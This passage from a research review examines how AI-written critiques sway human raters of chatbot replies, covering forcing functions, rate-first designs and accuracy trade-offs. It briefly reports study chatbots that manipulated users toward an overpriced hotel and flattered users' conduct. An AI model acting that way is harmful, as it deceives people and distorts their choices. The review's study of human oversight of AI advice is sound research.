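This method measures how much a rating depends on which critique the rater got, but it doesn't show that the dependence is unreasonable. The favorable critique may be that the reply respects the brother's confidence, and the unfavorable one that the mother may lend the money in ignorance. Both points are true, and a sensible person who hears only one of them will lean that way. A large gap is still a problem for a developer, even if every rater was sensible, because the stored ratings partly reflect which critique each rater was randomly assigned.

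### Asking again later

A third kind of evidence comes from asking the same people to rate the item again later without the critique. Two of the moral experiments described earlier, the one in Hong Kong and the one with deontological and utilitarian models, did this after two weeks.

If ratings later return to where they would have been without a critique, the critique probably acted as an anchor or raters went along with it temporarily, which is useful to know when comparing two screens. But a rater may also drift back because she has forgotten the critique's good objection, in which case her later rating is worse.

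A change that lasts until a retest is even harder to interpret, because the rater may just remember that she gave a 4 last time. Ratings also drift on their own, as some did in Hong Kong. A retest therefore needs a control group that rates twice without ever seeing a critique, which the pathology study lacked.

### Comparing raters with an independent panel

Finally, researchers can recruit a separate panel to rate the same items carefully without seeing the critiques. If one interface produces ratings closer to the panel's than another does, it has at least distorted ordinary human judgment less. This method works for any item, even if the critique contains no factual error.

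However, panel members can overlook things, so their ratings aren't an answer key. If all of them miss the promise to the brother, a critique that mentions it will move raters away from the panel's rating for a good reason, and the measure would count this as overreliance even though the AI had helped. A panel drawn from one country or profession will also make its own moral leanings part of the standard.

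Comparing a rater with the panel's average can also mislead. Suppose half the panel gives the loan reply a 6 and half gives it a 3. The average is 4.5, so a rater who gives a 4 or a 5 looks almost perfect even though no panelist agrees with her. It's better to compare the raters' whole spread of ratings with the panel's, and to check first how closely two random halves of the panel match each other, since no interface can be expected to bring raters closer to the panel than that.

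### When asking for a first rating changes the result

RAIR, RSR and the ordinary weight of advice all need a first rating, and asking for one can itself change reliance, partly because a rater who has entered a 6 may feel committed to it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure "changes the task itself". Asking for a first answer may have reduced overreliance in their study, but it may also have anchored people to that answer, which would help explain why they so seldom took correct advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), overreliance fell when the AI's input was delayed and shown selectively, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

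There is some evidence that writing down an initial answer matters less than one might think. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. In one study, 34 students entered their own figure before they saw five others. They stuck to their own figure 52.5% of the time, and their final estimates were off by 76.2 calories on average. In a second study, 45 students saw six estimates from other people right away and entered only a final figure, which was off by 76.0 calories on average.

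Students who saw a code letter instead of the food's name had no basis for an opinion of their own, and they did better in both studies, with an error of about 66. Apparently, just knowing the food led people to form an opinion silently and favor estimates close to it.

The 76.2 and 76.0 figures come from separate studies, and two groups can be equally accurate without relying on advice equally. The advice also came from people and was about calories. A moral rater would probably form a silent opinion too, but only if she reads the reply before the critique, and the plain screen doesn't require that order.

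A control group can settle the matter. The textbook chapter *14.2 True experiments* recommends the Solomon four-group design for measuring the effect of a preliminary test. Applied to moral rating, half of the raters see a critique and half don't, and within each half, some record a first rating and some don't. Suppose the critique is unfavorable and the average final ratings come out like this:

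| | No critique | Unfavorable critique |
|---|---|---|
| First rating recorded | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| No first rating | 5.8 | 4.4 |

The critique lowered ratings by 0.7 points among people who had rated first and by 1.4 among people who hadn't, so asking for a first rating halved its effect. Researchers who tested only people who rated first would have reported half the effect that the critique has on people who aren't asked for a first rating.

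However, the bottom row yields only averages. Without first ratings, researchers can't tell which raters changed their answers or calculate RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's first answer from a model of how people answer unaided, though they acknowledge that this is also an approximation. Researchers could also collect the first rating weeks earlier, as in the pathology study, which weakens the sense of commitment but allows ratings to drift.

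### When fewer copied mistakes mean lower accuracy

Even with perfect measures, the interface with less overreliance isn't always the better one. Suppose we know the right rating for each of 100 replies, and each reply comes with a critique. 80 of the critiques are sound, and 20 have the wrong verdict. With interface A, a plain screen, raters correctly rate 72 of the replies with sound critiques and 8 of those with flawed ones, for a total of 80. With interface B, which makes it harder to accept a critique quickly, they correctly rate 64 and 14, for a total of 78.

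B cuts the errors on flawed critiques from 12 to 6, but it adds 8 errors on sound critiques because raters now reject some good advice. Its overall accuracy is 78%, compared with 80% for A.

Which interface wins depends on how often the critic is wrong. Let *f* be the share of flawed critiques. Raters using A are right on 90% of replies with sound critiques and 40% of those with flawed ones. With B, the figures are 80% and 70%. So:

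accuracy with A = 0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.4*f* = 0.9 − 0.5*f*

accuracy with B = 0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.7*f* = 0.8 − 0.1*f*

B is more accurate when more than a quarter of the critiques are flawed, because 0.8 − 0.1*f* > 0.9 − 0.5*f* when *f* > 0.25. For any two interfaces with this kind of trade-off, the break-even share of flawed critiques is the accuracy lost on sound critiques divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained on flawed ones. Here that is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25.

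Testing raters without critiques also helps show whether they need the critic at all. Suppose these raters get 75% of both groups of replies right, or 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. They make 5 errors on the 20 replies with flawed critiques, so the critic accounts for a net 7 of A's 12 errors on those replies and 1 of B's 6.

| Share of critiques that are flawed | Interface A | Interface B | No critique |
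|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 40% | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% | 75% |

Above 50%, the best choice is to switch the critic off.

Schemmer and colleagues derived a related condition for when a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. Let *IA* be the number of cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and *CA* the number in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. If nothing changes in the cases where they already agree, the condition is

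RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*

The left side of the inequality counts the AI's errors that the person avoids, and the right side counts the good advice she turns down. The paper presents this as the test for a team that outperforms both of its members, but the inequality compares the team only with the AI. To beat the person working alone, the team must also satisfy RAIR × *CA* > (1 − RSR) × *IA*. In the hotel-review test, the AI was right on half of the reviews. People who saw its verdicts without highlights scored 53.9%, which was better than the AI but worse than the 55.5% they had scored with their own first answers.

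The interface that scores best in an overreliance experiment can also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the hotel-review test, the AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers picked a set on which it was right half the time so that they could observe enough reactions to bad advice. If interfaces A and B were tested that way, with half the critiques flawed, B would score 75% and A 65%. With a critic that is wrong 14% of the time, A would score about 83% and B about 79%. These figures assume that raters behave the same in both settings, but they may well become more careful when they notice that the critic is often wrong.

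A developer might also care about which kinds of errors raters make, not just how many. Errors that raters copy from one critic tend to point in the same direction, so averaging over many raters doesn't remove them, though it removes some of the raters' own scattered mistakes. In the original example, B prevents 6 errors on flawed critiques and causes 8 on sound ones. A developer who considers an error on a flawed critique more than 8/6, or about 1.33, times as harmful as an error on a sound one should choose B, even though only 20% of the critiques are flawed.

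For moral ratings, the hardest number to obtain is *f*, the share of critiques that are flawed. Auditors can count how many critiques in a sample misdescribe the item. But people who disagree about a moral question, such as how much a promise to a brother matters, will also disagree about which critiques are flawed, so they may disagree about which interface is more accurate.

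## Cognitive forcing functions: delays, questions and required reasoning

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision and prompts reasoning. On a rating screen, it could be a wait before the critique appears, a question about the reply, or a box for the rater's reasons. Researchers have tried such steps on meal choices, office writing, emissions tables and chats about travel plans. None of the experiments below tested one on moral ratings, so any benefit for moral raters is an inference from those other tasks.

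### Origins in medical diagnosis

Doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early and stop looking for others. Warning them helps little, because a doctor who has made the mistake already feels sure. In 2003, Pat Croskerry proposed "cognitive forcing strategies", prompts that interrupt a doctor's automatic reasoning at a point chosen in advance. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives the example of a patient whose asthma treatment isn't working. The doctor takes a "diagnostic time-out" and asks whether the patient has asthma at all, instead of adding another drug. Checklists serve the same purpose. One in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* has ten questions for spotting risky situations, including whether there is a diagnosis the doctor must not miss.

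The medical evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' decisions in practice cases, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors in another set of cases. Training may be weaker because people have to remember it at the right moment, while a checklist is in front of them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice, citing hospital research in which steps at the time of decision worked better than training. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that most studies of how doctors think took place in experiments or simulations.

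Dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"), is the usual explanation for why forcing functions should work. A pause allows time for deliberate reasoning, but it can't supply missing knowledge, and *Diagnostic Errors* notes a dispute over how many wrong diagnoses come from not knowing enough. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think of it during a time-out. Similarly, a rater who pauses over the loan reply may still not think of the user's promise to her brother.

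Buçinca and colleagues use the theory to explain why adding explanations to AI advice often fails to reduce overreliance. Checking every explanation is tiring, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. Even an unchecked explanation can improve that impression. A forcing function is meant to return their attention to each individual suggestion.

### The meal experiment

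Buçinca and colleagues showed photos of meals to 199 US crowdworkers. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI gave advice, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate instead of the main source.

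The experiment compared six designs, one of which offered no AI advice. Two plain explanation designs immediately showed the AI's four best replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs. In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see the advice. In "update", they made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their answer. In "wait", they looked at the photo for 30 seconds under the message "AI is processing the image" before the advice appeared. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs.

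When the AI was wrong, people using the plain designs agreed with its choice of ingredient to remove 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also led to more correct answers on those questions, but didn't improve performance overall.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
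| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On the questions where the AI erred, people without AI did best, finding the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. The plain designs lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points, less than half of the loss.

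The overall scores barely differed because most of the AI's advice was good, and people using the forcing designs apparently followed less of that good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people using the plain designs removed the right ingredient, compared with 67% of those using the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore lost 5 points on good advice and gained 19 on bad advice. By the break-even formula from the previous section, they improve accuracy once the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. For getting both choices right, the gain was only 6 points and the implied loss nearly 5, so the break-even error rate is above 40%. These estimates are rough, since the overall differences could be due to chance. Still, a developer whose critic errs on one reply in ten shouldn't expect a more accurate dataset from adding a forcing function.

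Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among three forcing designs: making people wait 30 seconds, making them commit to an answer first, and letting them choose whether to see the advice. But each design had only about 45 users, so one may be moderately better than the others.

### Who benefited and who liked it

Participants also answered four questions about their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues split them into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The share who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group but only from 3% to 6% in the low group, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

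They conclude that forcing functions mainly help people who enjoy thinking and may widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Both groups gained almost equally in finding the ingredient to remove, and a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The people who enjoyed thinking were also no more skeptical of the AI. With the plain designs, they agreed with its wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoyed thinking less, who more often made their own mistakes instead.

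Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but those two differences were significant only in the high group. Across all participants, those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But it may partly reflect differences between people, because someone who generally trusts AI will probably both rate a design highly and follow bad advice. Either way, raters' preferences are a poor guide to which design protects them from a mistaken critique.

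### Questions about the AI's output

Unlike a delay, a question can point people toward something specific to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as a summary of product reviews, and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step of its plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

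Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who were asked "what if" accepted the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the question about assumptions may have done nothing and the what-if question may have made people worse. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the question about assumptions as in the control group. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit either.

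Everyone, including the control group, also had to write feedback on each draft, with the chance of a bonus for doing it well, so all four groups had some reason to think. An extra question may matter more to people who otherwise only have to press a button. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the people who got it accepted more flawed drafts than any other group.

Questions written by an AI have done no better. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people planned meals for managing diabetes with one of six kinds of support. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion produced a borderline increase in engagement and didn't significantly improve accuracy. Showing the AI's confidence improved both. With only 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions, but Chen and colleagues suspect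 that the questions gave people too much to process.

In moral rating, an AI that writes the reflective questions may also pass on its moral leanings through them. The chatbot in the Hong Kong study shifted people's moral ratings largely by asking questions. Fixed questions that a person has written and checked for slant would be safer.

Another option is a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work it out themselves. A critique of the loan reply might say only "Consider what happens on Friday" and let the rater find the problem, if there is one. Ghosh and colleagues count partial explanations among the designs that have reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a finding that they reduce it less than full explanations do. A partial critique could also make a false claim harder to catch, because a rater can't check a claim against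 the reply if the critique only hints at it.

### When a written answer adds nothing

*AI Watchdog* compared a plain warning with one that people had to answer in writing. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them toward an overpriced hotel. Without any protection, they went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to answer the warning in writing, the rate was not detectably different from the rate without any protection.

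The researchers suggest that writing may have taken up the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, though they did not test this. They also suggest that people who have to write about a choice may talk themselves into it. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from writing, but it is evidence against the assumption that a more demanding step must work better.

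The warning's success may not carry over to moral questions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied conversations about personal issues with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as morally acceptable. It found that warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A label is not a forcing function, since people can ignore it. But if people can recognize that a chatbot is flattering them and still accept its view of their conduct, a prompt that only makes raters more suspicious of a critic may not change their ratings.

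### Extra work for disagreeing

A required answer can also backfire when only one choice triggers it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

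People who had to provide corrections accepted more of the AI's wrong figures and rejected fewer of its right ones, even though the requirement might seem like a good way to make them look at the table. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues took account of people's characteristics and the time they had spent. The requirement seems to have made people more likely to accept the AI's figures without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

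Many rating screens could have the same flaw. Suppose a rater can accept the critic's 2 for the loan reply with one click but must justify any other rating in writing. A manager might add this rule to discourage careless disagreement, but it would also make agreeing the easiest way to finish. Requiring a reason for every rating removes this difference in effort.

People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules. In a critique, a false claim about what the chatbot said resembles a wrong-cell error, while giving candor too much weight is at least as hard to spot as a misapplied rule.

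### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. This differs from the view that people overrely because fast thinking takes over. If verifying an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, people will often skip both and accept the AI's answer. They expect people to check more when checking is easy compared with doing the task, or when a correct answer is worth more to them.

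They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The line reduced overreliance in large mazes, where solving the maze alone was laborious but following the line was easy, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow than the line, and people who got them overrelied more.

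In another version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall, to make the mistake obvious. No one in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though it had only 15 people. People also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

Whether money helps is less clear outside the maze tasks. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus, which had no meaningful effect. But the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%, so most people could expect to earn nothing extra by trying harder. Developers can't pay raters for correct moral ratings without an answer key. They could pay raters for catching false statements in critiques, but this would reward fact-checking rather than moral judgment.

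The basic idea fits in a simple inequality, which is much cruder than the account in the maze paper. Let *f* be the chance that the critique contains an error that checking would reveal, *v* the number of seconds the rater would be willing to spend to avoid recording a mistaken rating, and *c* the number of seconds that checking takes. She checks if

*f* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a fifth of critiques contain such an error and the rater would spend up to 60 seconds to avoid a mistake. Checking a critique is then worth up to 12 seconds of her time. She won't check if rereading the loan reply takes 20 seconds, but she would if a link in the critique took her straight to the relevant sentence and cut the time to 5 seconds.

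Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. This fits Buçinca's results and helps explain the results with the emissions tables, where it took more effort to reject the AI's answer instead. On this view, a wait helps because the rater can use it to check. If she has to wait 15 seconds anyway with the reply in front of her, the 20-second check adds only 5 seconds.

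Under dual-process theory, the interruption itself may help, even if it doesn't make checking easier. An experiment could compare the two accounts by hiding the reply during the wait. If people still caught more of the critic's errors than they would without a wait, the pause must help in some way other than making checking easier. None of the experiments here tried this. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their cost-benefit account holds for tasks without a correct answer. A rater who wonders how much candor should count can't look up the answer in 20 seconds, and may never find out whether thinking about it improved her rating. Under the cost-benefit account, we would therefore expect her to mostly accept the critic's weighting, or keep her own, without much thought.

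### A delay and a required reason in the loan case

Suppose the software hides the critique for 20 seconds after the rater opens the loan reply. She will probably notice the critique's false claim if she uses that time to read the whole reply, but if she looks at her phone instead, she will be as easy to mislead as on the plain screen.

The delay may also make a rater less willing to accept a good objection, because she may have silently settled on a 6 by the time the critique appears. A forced wait is therefore partly like asking for a first rating without recording it.

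If there is no delay but the rater has to write a reason before the software accepts her rating, she can reword the critique as "The reply leaves it up to the brother" and give a 2. The developer would then have a copied rating that looks carefully considered because it has a reason attached. Copying would be harder if she had to select the sentence in the reply that best supports her rating. While looking for a sentence that leaves everything to the brother, she would probably come across the one that doesn't leave everything to him.

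Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions can also be adapted to this case as "What would have to be true of the reply for this objection to be right?" The objection is right only if the chatbot never told the user to speak up, which the rater can check. A what-if question, such as how her rating would change if the reply had been more candid, could lead her to reason from the false claim without testing it. This might be why the what-if group did worst in the writing tasks, but that is speculation.

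It also matters whether a question directs the rater to the reply or to the critique. The participants in Japan who read ChatGPT's counterargument aloud had paid attention to it, and about a third of them changed sides. A rater who has to summarize the critique before continuing may understand it better and be more persuaded by it, even if it is wrong.

### Hundreds of items

Most of these experiments were short. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, Beck's checked ten tables, and Ghosh's reviewed five drafts in an hour. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mainly evaluated such designs within single sessions, so we don't know whether the effects last when, for example, a professional rater scores hundreds of replies in a week.

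Over 300 replies, a 20-second delay adds 100 minutes, and a written reason that takes 30 seconds adds two and a half hours. Raters will look for ways to save that time, especially if the developer pays them per item. They may open a second task during the delay or paste the same sentence into every box. Even an honest rater may stop thinking about a question after answering it 200 times. The software would still record each step as complete, so the developer would see no sign that the step had stopped working.

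Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A delay on one reply in ten would cut the 100 minutes to 10. Choosing the right tenth is difficult, because a developer who knew which critiques were wrong could remove them. In the asthma example, the doctor takes a time-out when something unexpected happens, not at regular intervals. A rating screen could do the same when the critic's verdict is far from what raters usually give similar replies, or when a rater accepts a harsh verdict within a few seconds. These triggers would miss a wrong critique whose score looks ordinary, such as a 5 for a reply with a serious flaw.

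The planted-error test from the previous section can also show whether a forcing function wears off. A developer could run it on a few of each rater's first 50 items and again on a few of the last 50. If the false claims lower ratings by 0.3 points at the start and by 0.9 at the end, raters have become easier to mislead. Running the same test on the plain screen would show whether the cause is tiredness or the forcing function losing its effect. If results on the two screens no longer differ by the last 50 items, the forcing function is taking up raters' time without protecting them.

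## Recording a rating before the critique is revealed

A forced wait gives the rater time to form her own view of a reply, but it doesn't record whether she did. A rate-first design requires her to record a rating before the critique appears, then lets her revise it. The "update" design in the meal experiment was a version of this, and it did about as well as making people wait or click for advice. Other researchers have directly compared having the person go first with having the AI go first in court cases, loan applications, X-rays and medical diagnosis. Those tasks have known or agreed answers and involve no moral ratings, so we can only infer how the findings apply to moral raters.

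### How the design works

In the loan case, the screen first shows only the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The rater gives the reply a 6 out of 7, marks her confidence as 4 out of 5, and presses a button that locks both answers. The critique then appears, with its verdict of 2. She can keep her 6 or enter a new rating, and the software stores her initial and final ratings and the confidence score.

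Without the lock, she could change the 6 after reading the critique, and the developer would no longer know what she had thought on her own. If the 6 is still selected when the screen asks for her final rating, and she only has to press "Next", keeping it is easier than changing it. The extra work of changing a rating could make raters reject good critiques, just as extra work for disagreeing made people accept more of the AI's errors in the emissions tables. Asking her to select a number again, even the same one, makes the two choices equally easy.

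The confidence score helps predict who will change their rating. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answers. Where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37% chance at 4 and 25% at 5. The analysis controlled for who was right, so the reason isn't simply that confident people had better answers. If a rater marks 5 for confidence and then changes her rating from 6 to 2, the item deserves a second look, because she has either discovered a serious mistake or given in to the critic.

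### The rater's own view as the anchor

On the plain screen, the first rating the rater sees may be the critic's 2, while in a rate-first design it is her own 6. Anchoring remains, but the anchor is now her own view, and she may stay too close to it when the critique is right.

A rater who records a rating before seeing the critique has read the reply first and has also committed to a number. Either could reduce the critique's influence on the final rating. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) offer some evidence in *Bias by Necessity* that reading order matters by itself. They asked 289 people trivia questions, such as the length of the Nile, and showed them background information and a number that was clearly too high or too low. Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the number, but it influenced estimates less when it came after the background information. This is weak support, because the number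 wasn't advice and the effect size in the paper doesn't match the averages it reports.

Commitment probably adds to the effect. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) cites earlier research in which people found it hard to reverse a decision, partly because they favor evidence for what they already believe. It also compares reopening a finished judgment to resuming an interrupted task, which takes mental effort.

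*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern in opinions that people formed from online reviews. AI summaries of the reviews had the most influence when people saw them first, especially if the summaries were negative. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinions after seeing the summary. These opinions resemble moral ratings more than trivia answers do, because they have no answer key. However, people in this study read other people's reviews before seeing the AI summary, rather than recording a rating of their own.

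Many of the moral raters in Hong Kong and Japan changed their ratings after seeing the AI's input, even though they had recorded their own ratings first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's input before rating.

### Predictions about defendants and borrowers

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 US crowdworkers how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Another 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. Some saw a statistical model's risk estimate with each case, while others made a prediction, saw the estimate, and predicted again.

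Green and Chen scored each prediction from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 30% risk to a borrower who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the estimate from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
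| People who predicted first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who predicted first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who predicted first did best in both tasks, though by small margins. Most of their advantage over people without the model was already there in their first predictions, before they saw the model's estimate for that case. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the model's estimates on some cases had trained people to make better predictions on others.

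The same kind of training would be a problem for moral ratings. If a rater has read 50 critiques that rank candor above keeping promises, she may apply the same priority to the next reply before its critique appears. Her first rating would then reflect the critic's influence even though she hadn't seen that critique. Green and Chen could see that the training helped because they knew what the defendants and borrowers went on to do. With moral ratings, a developer could detect a drift by comparing these raters' first ratings over time with those of people who never see critiques, but couldn't tell whether the drift was an improvement.

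Predicting first did not make people more selective about when to follow the model. In both tasks, the model's influence on a prediction was unrelated to how good its estimate was in that case. Predicting first did improve fairness, however. When people saw the estimate from the start, their departures from it were 2.3 percentage points harsher on Black defendants than on white ones, compared with 0.6 points when they predicted first.

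Fogliato and colleagues report a less favorable result from an earlier court experiment, in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. It found no anchoring effect and no difference in accuracy between making one's own prediction first and seeing the AI's first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzed that experiment and concluded that predicting first can improve reliance but doesn't necessarily help people recognize when the AI is likely to do better than they are.

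### Doctors who answer before the AI

Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its assessment from the start were only marginally more accurate than the others, because they also adopted its mistakes.

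Answering first took no extra time, but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If a rating screen has a button for flagging difficult items, raters who have committed to an answer might press it less often.

The X-ray task is somewhat closer to moral rating than the court tasks are. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it, and the researchers picked images on which the panel disagreed. The study had only 19 participants, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

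*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with a customized GPT-4. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85% overall. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The 3-point gap in final scores could be due to chance, but the physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

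The trial's reported results do not separate out cases where the AI was wrong, so they provide little evidence about overreliance. They do suggest that answering first can be a disadvantage when the AI is good.

### What people lose by keeping their own answer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. People adopted the AI's correct answer in only 34% of the cases where their own answer was wrong (a RAIR of 0.34), and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong (an RSR of 0.80).

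Out of every 100 decisions, the AI could have corrected about 21 wrong answers and spoiled about 13 right ones. At those rates, people accept about 7 of the 21 corrections and about 3 of the 13 errors, a gain of 4 or 5 correct answers over working alone. If they adopted the AI's answer every time it disagreed with them, the gain would be 8. By being cautious, they avoided about 10 errors but missed about 14 corrections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar imbalance, in which people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

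We can't attribute all of this to recording an answer first, because people answered an item, saw the AI's advice and revised right away in only three of the ten datasets. In three others, they judged the same items again in a later round. For the remaining four, Berger and colleagues estimated how often people accepted advice by comparing groups with and without the AI.

People may reject good advice because they can't tell it from bad advice, or because they are reluctant to take advice at all. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of cases apart. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that people adopt when they disagree with it, and *F* the share of wrong advice:

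discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. Overall rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63.

If people using another hypothetical screen adopted 50% of correct advice and 33% of wrong advice, their *d′* would be 0.44, almost the same as before, but their *c* would be only 0.22. They would overrely more but be about as good at telling right advice from wrong. The X-ray and court results suggest that answering first mainly raises *c*. If so, a rate-first design would probably make people less likely to adopt both good and bad critiques, and it would improve accuracy only if enough of the critiques were bad.

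### Critiques that respond to the first rating

A first answer may protect people less if the AI can respond to it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 crowdworkers choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Some participants immediately saw the AI's choice, which for Natalie was Pilates, with reasons for it. Others chose first and then saw a comparison of their choice with the AI's. If they had picked resistance training, they read that it might build more muscle but that Pilates did more for flexibility.

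When the AI was wrong, people who chose first ended up with its answer 59% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw ordinary reasons from the start. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that advice aimed at a person's own choice was more persuasive, and so canceled the protection that earlier studies found. That is plausible, but no group chose first and then saw ordinary reasons, so the comparison can't show that the personal response caused the result.

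Another possible explanation is that many participants made the same mistake as the AI on their own, and recording a first answer can't protect against a shared mistake. The AI's wrong suggestion was the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to choose unaided. The software then gave reasons for that answer to participants who had already chosen it.

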